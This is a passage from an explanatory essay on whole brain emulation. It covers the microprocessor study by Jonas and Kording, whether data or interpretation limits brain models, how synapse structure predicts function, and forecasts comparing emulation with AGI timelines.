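The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute, did derive a number, but for a different question. His *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012) argued that completely understanding a living system would mean probing a large fraction of the interactions among its parts. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* explains that Koch used the Bell number, which counts the ways of sorting a set of objects into groups. Three objects can be sorted in five ways (all together, all separate, or any one of them apart from the other two), and ten objects in 115,975. For the 2 million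 neurons Koch considered in the visual cortex, the Bell number has nearly ten million digits. Even if the capacity to test these combinations kept doubling, as computing power has under Moore's law, the work would take around 10 million years.

This is a good argument against testing every combination, but nobody proposes to do that, and most of the combinations correspond to nothing in the brain. Two million neurons with a few thousand synapses each have several billion connections, which computers can handle, and a wiring diagram identifies them. Koch also observed that the problem shrinks if the brain consists of modules, as electronic circuits do, because researchers would then need to study only the interactions between modules.

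*Will we ever understand the brain?* (Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, 2025) asked 12 researchers how long understanding the brain might take, and none offered a calculation. Julia Harris could not imagine a point at which anyone could say the brain was understood. Martin Munz did not expect it in our lifetime, and Ehud Ahissar said full understanding would take forever but practical understanding would come gradually. Dileep George of DeepMind found the date hard to predict because the obstacles are partly social, such as keeping a team on the right targets for long enough.

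The Allen Institute, which Allen founded, has become fairly optimistic about emulation. Its *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) describes human brain emulation as a matter of "when, not if", and probably a few decades away. It estimates three to eight years for the fly and the larval zebrafish. These estimates cover the whole project, including data collection, so they don't show how long interpretation would take once the data were complete.

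The closest thing to a measured lag comes from the worm, whose wiring diagram of about 300 neurons dates from 1986. More than three decades later, Koch said, "We don't even understand the brain of a worm" (Tompa 2019, *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain*). But this is one case, and it is weak evidence of how long interpretation takes unless the wiring diagram contained everything researchers needed. "Decades" is therefore best read as an informed guess.

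### A microprocessor with a complete connectome

The argument also needs a reason to think that better data alone won't solve the problem. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to a computer chip. They could collect all the data they wanted, and they already knew how the chip worked, so they could tell whether the methods had found the right answer.

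The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari Video Computer System. An earlier project, Visual6502, had dissolved the chip's casing in sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a light microscope, and traced the circuits with software and human labor, much as connectomics teams trace neurons. This produced a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator used the list to calculate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, generating about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

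Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviors. They simulated the first ten seconds of each game, enough for more than 250 frames of video. Nobody played the games, because the simulator ran at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed and had no joystick.

Electrical engineers have a standard explanation of how such a chip works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and repeats the cycle. An instruction may move numbers between small stores called registers or send them to an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of their methods would lead someone to this explanation.

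The first analysis used an algorithm that groups components by their pattern of connections. Applied to the part of the chip containing three registers, it sorted the transistors into several types. One type held information in step with the clock, others mostly inverted signals, and another controlled transfers between the registers and a shared data line. The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups reflected a complicated mixture of local and global circuitry. Neuroscientists would be pleased to find cell types this clear, but these groups did not come close to explaining how the chip executes an instruction.

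Jonas and Kording next disabled the transistors one at a time, by jamming each in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. About 1,565 of the transistors made no difference and 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. The transistors perform elementary operations, such as part of an addition, and have no special connection with any game. But a researcher who reasoned about these results as people often reason about brain injuries might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

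Recordings of single transistors were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn, as physiologists do for neurons in the visual system. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording present has any direct role in setting a pixel's brightness.

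They also looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost independent, yet a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often many would switch together. Researchers have found the same pattern in real neurons and hoped it would reveal how the cells interact. In the chip, very simple interactions produced the pattern, and it didn't reveal what those interactions were for.

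Averaging activity over whole regions of the chip, to imitate the field potentials that electrodes record from brain tissue, produced rhythms that varied by region. Their spread of frequencies resembled a brain's, but the chip's rhythms are by-products of its computation and reveal little about how information flows through it.

To trace how information flows through a microprocessor, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the future activity of another. The test correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, and the decoder's influence on the status bits. But it falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder when the chip was running Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip was running Pitfall.

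Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Some followed the chip's clock, and one followed its switching between reading and writing memory. This was the most successful result, but they could recognize the signals only by comparing them with 25 others whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has a list of known signals like that for a brain.

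Each method found real structure in the data, and the findings often looked like published findings about brains. None revealed the cycle of fetching and decoding instructions, or the adders. Missing data can hardly explain this, since Jonas and Kording had every connection and every signal. They suggest that the most obvious help would have been better theories, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. This fits the claim that the main shortage is of ideas.

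Evidence from one chip is limited. Jonas and Kording used classic methods and recorded only the start-up of three games, so much of what the processor can do never appeared in the data. They could have learned more by controlling exactly which instructions it ran, though neuroscientists have no equivalent way to isolate one computation in a brain. They blame neuroscientists' current approaches and do not claim that neuroscientists could never understand the chip. Still, the chip was in most ways easier to study than a brain because it had only a few thousand parts, all identical and deterministic.

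### How the copy of the chip was made

Before neuroscientists tried these analyses and failed, other people had already emulated the chip by turning photographs of it into a program that ran Donkey Kong. The program needed the wiring and a rule for how a transistor responds to the voltages at its three terminals. It contained no theory of adders, instructions or video games.

So the study shows that explanation is hard even with perfect data, but not that emulation needs explanation. If anything, it is evidence that emulation can do without it. Cannon had already made this point in reply to Allen in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), and Robin Hanson has made it too.

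Lichtman seems to accept this. In the Nautilus interview, he said we will never have a holistic understanding of the brain, and compared the question to asking whether someone understands New York City. But he also said that a network wired like a human brain would work without our understanding it, much as deep learning does. Arjun Bharioke, one of the researchers the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre interviewed, also separates replicating the brain from understanding it, and would not count a replica as an understanding.

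Copying the chip did require some understanding. The microscope images missed one layer of the silicon, so people had to infer another 1,018 transistors, more than a fifth of the total, from the layout of the surrounding circuits. To do that, they needed to know how engineers build logic gates. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to require roughly this kind of knowledge, of small parts rather than a theory of the whole. But the brain has no design conventions that researchers could use to fill in what a scan misses.

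The bigger difference is that engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves, while no technique can yet recover from a scan how each neuron turns its inputs into outputs. Neurons, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge, are "stochastic and vastly more complex". They also have several orders of magnitude more inputs than transistors.

If the Visual6502 team had not known how a transistor works, they could have measured one on a bench and applied the result to all 3,510 transistors in their simulation. How well this would work for neurons depends on how much they differ from one another. Jonas and Kording say that the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and Jain and Lichtman say that the fly may have more than a thousand. Measuring a thousand types would be laborious, but money and machines could speed it up. If experience has tuned each cell so that it needs its own measurements, researchers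 face millions or billions of measurements and will have to infer most of the values indirectly.

Allen and Greaves believed that circuits vary in this way, and they denied that scanning would offer a shortcut. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because we would also "need to know how everything functions together". The example better supports the need to understand the parts than the need to understand the whole. A programmer who knew the anatomy and how feathers, muscles and air behave could calculate the flight without a theory of flying. The anatomy alone would not be enough, and neither would a connectome without knowledge of what its neurons do.

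Konrad Kording has argued that inferring function from data is fundamentally hard, especially at scale. He made the argument at a workshop reported in *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), a newsletter from the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation. He suggested new measurements at the level of molecules as a remedy. If those measurements are necessary, some of the apparent lag in interpretation is really a shortage of data.

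The Carboncopies Foundation thinks the bottleneck has moved toward building and validating working models and is "no longer data collection alone", though it says recording detailed activity in living brains remains difficult. To help with validation, it generates artificial brains whose workings are known, so researchers can check whether their methods recover the right model. Jonas and Kording recommended their chip for much the same purpose. The foundation has an interest in this diagnosis because it is organizing the competition meant to solve the problem. It is optimistic about timing and does not claim that interpretation will lag the data by decades.

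### Which job each author means

Sorting these claims by the three jobs of interpretation separates most of the pessimism from the work that an emulation requires.

| Source | What is hard or missing | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | A deep understanding of cognition | Explanation |
| Allen and Greaves, on copying brains | How the scanned parts behave and work together | Model fitting |
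| Koch | Probing enough interactions for complete understanding | Explanation |
| Frégnac, as cited by Fairhall | An overarching theory and a definitive experiment | Explanation |
| Jonas and Kording | Recovering how a fully mapped chip processes information | Explanation |
| Fairhall | Answers to questions, as opposed to more measurements | Explanation |
| Kording, at the Carboncopies Foundation workshop | Inferring function from data | Model fitting |
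| Carboncopies Foundation | Building and validating working models | Model fitting |
| Jain and Lichtman | How circuits compute, learn and produce behavior, plus physiological values that the wiring omits | Explanation and model fitting |

None of them expects reconstruction to lag for decades. Jain and Lichtman think tracing by hand is hopeless at this scale, but they think AI has already removed much of the labor. They worry more about the two remaining jobs, which they would bring closer together by counting accurate prediction and simulation as a form of understanding.

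A long wait for an explanation of the data would delay emulation only if researchers needed that explanation to fit a model. People who doubt that an inventory of the brain's parts can ever be complete suspect that researchers do need it.

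## The case that the decisive data have not been collected

In a summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), Zanichelli and colleagues say the main barrier to better models is the need for "more and higher-quality experimental data", rather than hardware or algorithms. They compare the data neuroscientists want to a library of hour-long color movies, and the data they have to a few minutes of blurry, stuttering black-and-white footage that covers barely one per cent of the scene. If they are right, interpretation has been slow partly because the existing data don't contain the answer.

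Two of the five authors build brain models. Philip Shiu worked on the fly feeding model, and Anton Arkhipov does computational research at the Allen Institute, so the call for more data does not come only from experimenters. The authors do have an interest in the field attracting money. Zanichelli and colleagues disclose that Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, and the summary ends with a list of projects that donors could fund, from about $100,000 to more than $10 billion.

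The claim about hardware is easy to accept for small animals, since a single modern chip can run a simulation of a worm's or a fly's brain. The claim about algorithms rests on improvements in model fitting. Modelers used to adjust a neuron's parameters by hand until the simulated voltage looked right. Later they used genetic algorithms, which try many sets of values and repeatedly recombine the best ones. Some newer simulators can calculate how a small change in any parameter would affect the model's error, so software can adjust all the parameters together, much as it does when training an AI system. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that all these methods are only as good as the measurements that constrain them.

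### What nobody has measured

Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm, but they capture less than those percentages suggest. Most of the fish recordings take about one picture a second. Some motor neurons in very young zebrafish fire 40 to 50 times a second during a burst, so one picture can blur dozens of spikes into a single brightness value. Voltage imaging is fast enough to separate the spikes, and one group has used it on 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons at over 200 pictures a second, but has presented data from only one fish. One of the larger worm datasets covers about 150 head neurons in some 60 animals, for 16 minutes each.

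The fruit fly has a complete wiring diagram, but its brain activity is hard to record because air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and distort the light used for imaging. One method films about 90 per cent of the brain's volume but cannot distinguish single cells, and another can distinguish them only in roughly the top third of the brain. The zebrafish had the best recordings of any animal when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, but people were still proofreading its connectome.

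Aligned datasets, which combine activity recordings and a wiring map from the same individual, are rarer still. The MICrONS consortium made one for a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. It filmed neurons while the mouse watched natural and artificial scenes, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope and found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. This took half a decade and covered about 0.2 per cent of the brain. People have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Even aligned datasets usually lack molecular labels, so modelers have to guess the properties of receptors and ion channels or infer them from activity.

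Chemical signals outside the synapses are the least measured of all. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signaling proteins that can carry signals between cells that share no synapse, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors. Some neuropeptides act within seconds, though neuroscientists have long regarded them as slow modulators. In zebrafish, researchers have working sensors for about six signaling chemicals, including dopamine and glutamate, but the brain uses more than 100 neuropeptides.

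Some of the shortage comes from data that exist but can't be used. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5 per cent of all neural data is publicly available, though this is a guess from private conversations. The Transmitter's *AI can't solve the brain without data that fit together* adds that measurements from different laboratories often aren't comparable. For example, a small voltage arises where the fluid in a recording pipette meets the fluid around the cell, shifting the measured voltage by 10 to 15 millivolts. Some laboratories correct for this and others don't, often without reporting whether they did. A model built on a mixture of these measurements could be wrong about when a neuron fires. The essay's author founded a company that developed a data management platform, so he has a stake in this diagnosis, but the example is a good one.

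This evidence shows that the data are incomplete, but a model might work without most of the missing data. The better argument that the decisive data have not been collected concerns what a recording can determine even in principle.

### Why watching is not enough

Suppose neuron C adds up its input from two other neurons, A and B:

C = w_A × A + w_B × B

Here w_A and w_B are the weights, or strengths, of the two connections. A and B always fire together, and each counts as 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't. Whenever they fire, C's response is 4. Many pairs of weights fit this recording perfectly:

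| Weight of A | Weight of B | C when both fire | C with A silenced | C with B silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 5 |

Recording for longer only yields the same equation, w_A + w_B = 4, and a better algorithm can't choose among its solutions because they all fit the data equally well. Silencing A while B fires determines both weights in a single trial. If C's response drops to 1, w_A is 3 and w_B is 1, and if it drops only to 3, w_A is 1 and w_B is 3.

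Real neurons rarely fire in perfect synchrony, but strong correlations still make the weights hard to estimate. When someone fits two weights to noisy data, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two inputs. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor is about 50, so the experimenter needs about 50 times as much recording to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs.

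The problem is much larger in a whole brain. The fly brain has roughly 50 million synapses, about 360 for each of its 140,000 neurons. Suppose, for illustration, that each synapse has one unknown weight and that the inputs to each neuron vary in only 50 independent ways during a recording. The recording then determines 50 combinations of weights per neuron, or 7 million in all, and leaves 43 million undetermined. This count leaves out the neurons' own unknown properties, such as thresholds and time constants.

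A model with the wrong weights can still predict well as long as the fly keeps doing what it did during the recording. Its predictions go wrong when neurons A and B stop firing together, perhaps because the fly meets something new or because learning has changed one of the connections. An emulation is supposed to handle such situations.

Unrecorded, or hidden, neurons can also skew the interactions measured between recorded ones. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2017) shows that different hidden circuits can produce nearly the same apparent interaction between two recorded neurons. A neuron is less likely to fire again just after a spike, and this effect can also be hard to distinguish from the influence of hidden neurons.

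In the example, suppose A excites C with a weight of 3 but also excites a hidden neuron that inhibits C by 2. The net effect of A on C is 1. Silencing A would reveal only this net effect, so to measure the direct weight of 3, researchers would have to find the hidden neuron and silence it too. The unrecorded fifth of a zebrafish brain can therefore distort estimates of the connections among the other four-fifths.

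### Narrowing the range of models

A wiring diagram removes most of the unknown weights. The fly's 140,000 neurons could in theory form nearly 20 billion one-way connections, but its 50 million synapses can account for at most 50 million of these, so at least 99.7 per cent of the possible weights are zero. The diagram can also help determine the rest. If it showed 30 synapses from A to C and 10 from B to C, and if strength were proportional to the number of synapses, the weights would be in the ratio 3 to 1. Since they add up to 4, they would be 3 and 1, and finding them would not require silencing a neuron.

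Limits on synapse strength also help. *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks* (2020) works out the shape of the set of all networks that fit the same responses. It identifies some synapses as "certain" because they appear with the same sign in all of those networks. In the example, if no weight could exceed 3.5, A and B would both have to excite C with a weight of at least 0.5. Their exact weights would remain unknown, but the fourth row of the table would be impossible.

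Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, asked how well wiring alone predicts neural activity. They built an artificial "teacher" network to represent a brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its activity. The student had the teacher's exact connections but different values for the properties of its neurons and synapses, roughly like a model built from a connectome without physiological data. The wiring often did not determine the network's activity, even when the network had to perform a particular task. But recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity, according to the abstract of a talk on the work in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) series, and the theory can identify which neurons are most useful to record.

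This result supports emulation but somewhat weakens the claim that the decisive data are missing. If a connectome and a well-chosen sample of recordings are enough, researchers may not need to record 90 per cent of a brain. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that real brains also have the sparse connections that make wiring more informative. However, the student differed from the teacher only in its parameter values. Someone modeling a real brain may also have the wrong equations or have left out a chemical signal that no recording captured.

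Perturbation experiments can expose such mistakes. They are most practical in the worm, where a group including Ed Boyden and Konrad Kording has proposed using them to work out what every neuron does. In zebrafish, single neurons are still hard to target reliably, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it intractable to perturb all 100,000 within the brief larval stage. Even at ten seconds per neuron, this would take more than 11 days without a break, while the brain grew and changed. Researchers will have to choose which neurons to perturb, and they need at least a rough model of the circuit to choose well.

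### A rule for brains too large to record

Physical limits will probably prevent anyone from recording the activity of every neuron in a mouse, let alone a human. But the wiring is mapped in preserved tissue, which stays still for as long as the imaging takes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect connectomes of large brains to arrive without the recordings needed to fit a model to them.

Their solution is to learn a rule for inferring function from structure. Researchers would first collect recordings, perturbation data, wiring and molecular labels from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and flies. They would train a model to predict how each neuron and synapse works from its shape, size and molecules, and check the predictions in animals where they can measure the right answer. They would then apply the rule to the connectome of a mouse or a human, using whatever partial recordings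 they had. The summary puts the cost of emulating a brain of under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Such a project would also help show which kinds of data improve a model and by how much.

The plan depends on the rule carrying over from small brains to large ones. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the worm may be a poor guide, because many of its neurons don't spike and it relies heavily on signals that bypass synapses. The zebrafish is more promising because it is a vertebrate with spiking neurons. The plan would also use recordings from slices of mammalian brain, which don't require a whole living animal and can supply some of the missing measurements directly. The best evidence that structure predicts function comes from such slices.

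### Synapse size and strength

Holler and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, measured the strength of connections in the mouse cortex and then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that synapse size and strength were linearly related. Until then, modelers who treated larger synapses as stronger were relying on a plausible assumption.

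*Structure and function of synapses in the first stages of processing* (Schuhknecht, 2019), a doctoral thesis, describes the same experiments. The team kept slices of mouse somatosensory cortex alive and inserted electrodes into pairs of neighboring neurons. They made one neuron fire many times and measured the average voltage change in the other. They also filled both cells with dye to find every place where the two might touch. Electron microscopy showed that most of the contacts that looked like synapses under a light microscope were not synapses. For each real synapse, the team measured the area of the postsynaptic density, a dark patch of proteins on the receiving side.

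Ten pairs of neurons passed all the quality checks, with 16 synapses between them. The average responses ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 millivolts. Across the pairs, response size correlated at 0.73 with the total area of the postsynaptic densities. Signals weaken as they travel along a dendrite to the cell body, where the electrode was, so a distant synapse can seem weaker than it is. Schuhknecht corrected for this with a computer model of a neuron, and the correlation remained.

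This is a careful result, but it comes from only ten pairs, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to above 0.9. The ten pairs also had larger responses on average than 38 other pairs that the team recorded but could not match to their synapses. All ten connections were between excitatory neurons of one type, in one layer of one area of the cortex.

Size also compresses several properties into one number. In the standard model of a synapse, the average response is

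N × P × Q

where N is the number of sites that can release a packet of neurotransmitter, P is the chance that each site releases one, and Q is the response to a single packet. Holler and colleagues found at least 2.7 release sites per synapse on average, which contradicts the older idea that each synapse has one. In Schuhknecht's analysis, bigger synapses had a higher P, while the links between size and the other two quantities were not statistically significant. Two synapses can have the same average strength and still behave differently, because one with a high P tends to run short of neurotransmitter sooner when it fires repeatedly. An emulation would need to get this right, and average strength alone doesn't reveal it.

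Older work in rats also gives reason for caution. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes a study by Markram and colleagues of paired neurons in a deeper layer of the cortex. The responses varied 20-fold but correlated only weakly with the number and positions of the synapses. Simulations suggested that the main cause was differences in the chance of neurotransmitter release, but the dye had obscured the details of the synapses, so differences in their size may also have contributed.

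Whole-brain fly models usually take the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila* partly supports this shortcut by showing that the count is a reasonable stand-in for total contact area. But it cautions that neither the count nor a partner's share of a neuron's input is guaranteed to predict strength accurately. Holler and colleagues showed that contact area predicts strength in the mouse, but researchers would have to make the same measurement in flies to establish that it does there too.

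Inferring function from structure therefore works for at least one property of one kind of synapse. A rule for a whole brain would also need to predict how inhibitory synapses behave, how each neuron turns its input into spikes and how its synapses change with use. Molecular labels might make this possible, but nobody has yet derived such a rule for even a small brain.

### Emulation as an inverse problem

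Critics of the view that missing data are the bottleneck can reply that turning such data into a working model is itself interpretation. Carboncopies' *Inverse Problem* makes this point formally by treating emulation as an inverse problem. A forward problem means calculating what a system will do from its known parts, such as C's response from the weights 3 and 1. An inverse problem means finding a model that would reproduce the system's observed behavior, such as working out the weights from C's responses.

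The example shows that inverse problems are hard because they may have many solutions. Carboncopies observes that the formal problem of brain emulation has received little attention in the literature. It concentrates on "functionalizing" connectomes, its word for turning a static map into a running model, because structural data are the most promising kind available for animals of every size. It also notes that the data needed depend on the goal. Behavior can be judged from the outside, but anyone who also cares about what the emulation experiences has to match its internal states to the brain's.

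The disagreement is partly about what counts as having the data. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the bottleneck has moved beyond data collection, but it mainly means structural data, and it lists the zebrafish among the animals with complete connectomes. Zanichelli and colleagues described the zebrafish maps as unfinished, and they regard the missing recordings of activity as the central problem. The two groups also overlap. Shiu spoke at the Carboncopies workshop where participants broadly agreed that the key bottleneck was validating models, and Kording advised on the data report.

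The two-neuron example suggests a way to tell whether the bottleneck is data or interpretation. If two models fit all the existing data equally well but would behave differently in some experiment, no analysis of those data can show which is right, and more data are needed. Interpretation is the bottleneck if the data already rule out every model but one and nobody can find it.

Researchers can apply this test to the artificial brains that the Carboncopies Foundation generates, but not to a real brain, because they don't know the right model for one. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* will score each method on how closely its model matches the known circuit's structure, activity and behavior. A method that fails with complete data needs improvement, whatever new data laboratories collect. Success would be weaker evidence, because a synthetic circuit contains only the mechanisms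 its designers thought to include.

For small animals, Zanichelli and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the missing measurements are specific, many are feasible, and without them the fitting problem often has no unique answer. Their argument is weaker for large brains. If nobody can ever record most of a mouse's neurons, an emulation of a mouse depends on a rule that infers function from structure, and finding that rule is a model-fitting problem. Zanichelli and colleagues themselves call inferring function directly from structure "an unsolved challenge".

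## The case that other AI will arrive before any human emulation

Some people think the argument over data and interpretation matters little for machine intelligence because they expect companies to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks) by other means, long before anyone emulates a human brain. They give three independent reasons. Engineers can borrow the brain's methods more easily than they can copy the brain, attempts to copy it will reveal those methods to AI companies before an emulation is finished, and AGI is forecast to arrive much earlier than emulation.

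### Borrowing the method

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gave the first reason in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, a post written by 2020. He mostly agrees with the pessimists about how hard it is to explain how brains work. One of his examples is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of thirty-odd neurons that drives the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have had its wiring diagram for decades and still can't fully explain how it works. But the cluster's function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in a single line of code.

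Byrnes generalizes from this that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary software that does the same thing. The circuit's mechanism may be hopelessly complicated, because evolution uses whatever physical effects are available. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit that performed a task with only 37 logic gates, which seemed impossibly few. The circuit relied on stray electrical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips, so copying it would be a foolish way to get the same function.

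He is most confident about the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain. He regards it as one fairly uniform learning machine that finds patterns, builds a model to predict what will happen, and uses the model to choose actions that bring reward. Any feature that helps it do this should be explainable by how it helps. He is less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks evolution stored our instincts. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and hurt them in another 499, in which case there may be no simple explanation of what it is for.

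This leads him to claim that human intelligence will be much easier to understand than the nervous system of a 100-neuron worm. He uses "human intelligence" to mean a known list of abilities, such as conversation and invention. A full account of the worm would have to cover every quirk that ever helped a worm survive, including some that matter once in five generations.

Byrnes therefore expects a rough explanation of how the cortex learns to come before a fitted model of a whole brain. Hanson, Sandberg and Bostrom hoped researchers could instead copy the parts before understanding the whole. Byrnes's argument is weakest on the cortex, because if its learning method is neither uniform nor simple, borrowing that method could take as long as copying the cortex. Byrnes calls his belief that researchers already vaguely understand the method a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling", and acknowledges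 that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries.

AI has advanced greatly since 2020 without anyone first discovering how the cortex learns. This supports his conclusion that AGI will arrive before emulation, though by a different route than he described.

### Partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, concerns what emulation research produces before it succeeds. Its author sets a high bar for a whole emulation, which must behave as a person would over long periods and so must be able to learn. A partial brain emulation is anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. It could be an accurate long-run model of a single neuron, and the author extends the term to methods for making such models. The argument goes roughly like this:

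1. A brain has many parts and processes, and some are much harder to scan and model than others.
2. Researchers will therefore capture some of them long before the rest.
3. If what they have captured is not powerful, they are still far from a whole emulation. If it is powerful, AI developers can take it and build on it.
4. A whole emulation needs nearly every part, while AI developers need only the useful ones, so the developers will benefit first.

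The author would welcome a true human emulation because it would start with human values and might help people through the dangers of AGI. But the author thinks solving only part of the problem, anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, would do harm by speeding up AI that lacks those values.

If a project emulated a mouse's cortex as practice for emulating a human brain, a rival could copy the mouse model, enlarge it many times over and train it with standard machine learning while the first team moved on to larger animals. The rival wouldn't need the result to still resemble a mouse.

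The author has a similar worry about using machine learning to fill gaps in the data, which Zanichelli and colleagues seem to allow. If a team lacks the measurements to copy the brain exactly and instead trains its model to perform well, it adds abilities that did not come from the brain. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then drift away from human behavior, because its way of learning isn't human, but AI companies could still use it.

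The post considers several ways around the problem. A secret project might keep its partial results from leaking, but the author doubts that anyone could keep such a large effort secret. A team could model only the brain's fast electrical activity and leave out learning, but the author thinks the resulting one-minute person would be about as useful as a current language model, which AI companies already have. Or a team could copy the brain without trying to understand it, which the author considers coherent in principle but impractical.

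Byrnes agrees in the comments that copying without understanding is impractical. He notes that even the fastest modern computer can't run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating individual transistors. This analogy is weaker than it looks because transistors switch millions of times a second or more, while neurons in the cortex fire far less often. That difference is partly why existing hardware might be enough for a simple model of a human brain.

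So far there is little direct evidence for the harm argument. Its author is not a neuroscientist, formed these views recently, and accepts that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI. The author's explanation is that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced enough to offer AI much. Some investors expect that to change. The post describes a company called Flourish, which has $500 million in funding. One of its neuroscientists wants to collect data to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

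One commenter objects that leaks from emulation research hardly matter, because AI companies are advancing well without them. The author replies that if governments paused AI development, emulation research would undermine the pause by continuing to produce new AI methods. The author also argues that people who hope an emulation could rescue humanity from AI must believe that human brains have important abilities that AI lacks. A successful emulation project would have put those abilities into a computer some time before it finished.

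The second answer is a good reply to anyone who wants emulations to compete with AI. But it also means the potential harm shrinks as AI improves, because a partial emulation can only leak abilities that AI still lacks.

### The dates

Forecast dates for AGI moved much closer in late 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They changed their dates after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by a rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and it attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration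 to AI itself.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI, which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, from full AGI, which can do everything human minds can, including devising new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028, and Digg reported in November 2026 that he had raised his estimate to about 65 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer timeline, as he said in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published that month.

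| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | About 65 per cent likely before 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median estimate of 2040 |
| Schons | First human emulation | Late 2040s on an optimistic estimate, possibly 20 to 50 years later |

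The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the last row describes a much less capable system. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, points out that forecasts for human emulation are generally about simulating a brain for a few seconds. An emulation that could do a job would need to learn, and would presumably take longer to develop.

Erdil's median forecast of 2040 still leaves a one-in-two chance of a later date, so the order is not certain. The harm argument comes from someone who expects AGI to be more than 20 years away, and Byrnes puts the chance of that at somewhat under half. If AGI does take that long, it and the first human emulation could plausibly arrive in the same decade. Neither the harm argument nor Byrnes's relies on AGI coming soon, because both are about which discoveries have to come first.

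The dates also reflect budgets. According to the memo, fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, and the field probably receives in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Spending on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, according to the memo, but is unlikely to happen before AGI arrives.

Emulations would also be an expensive source of intelligence. Running one on 20,000 rented H100 chips would cost $40,000 an hour at the memo's price of $2 per chip-hour. If it ran at one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Chips will be cheaper by the 2040s, but that will make other AI cheaper too.

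### Emulation as a hedge

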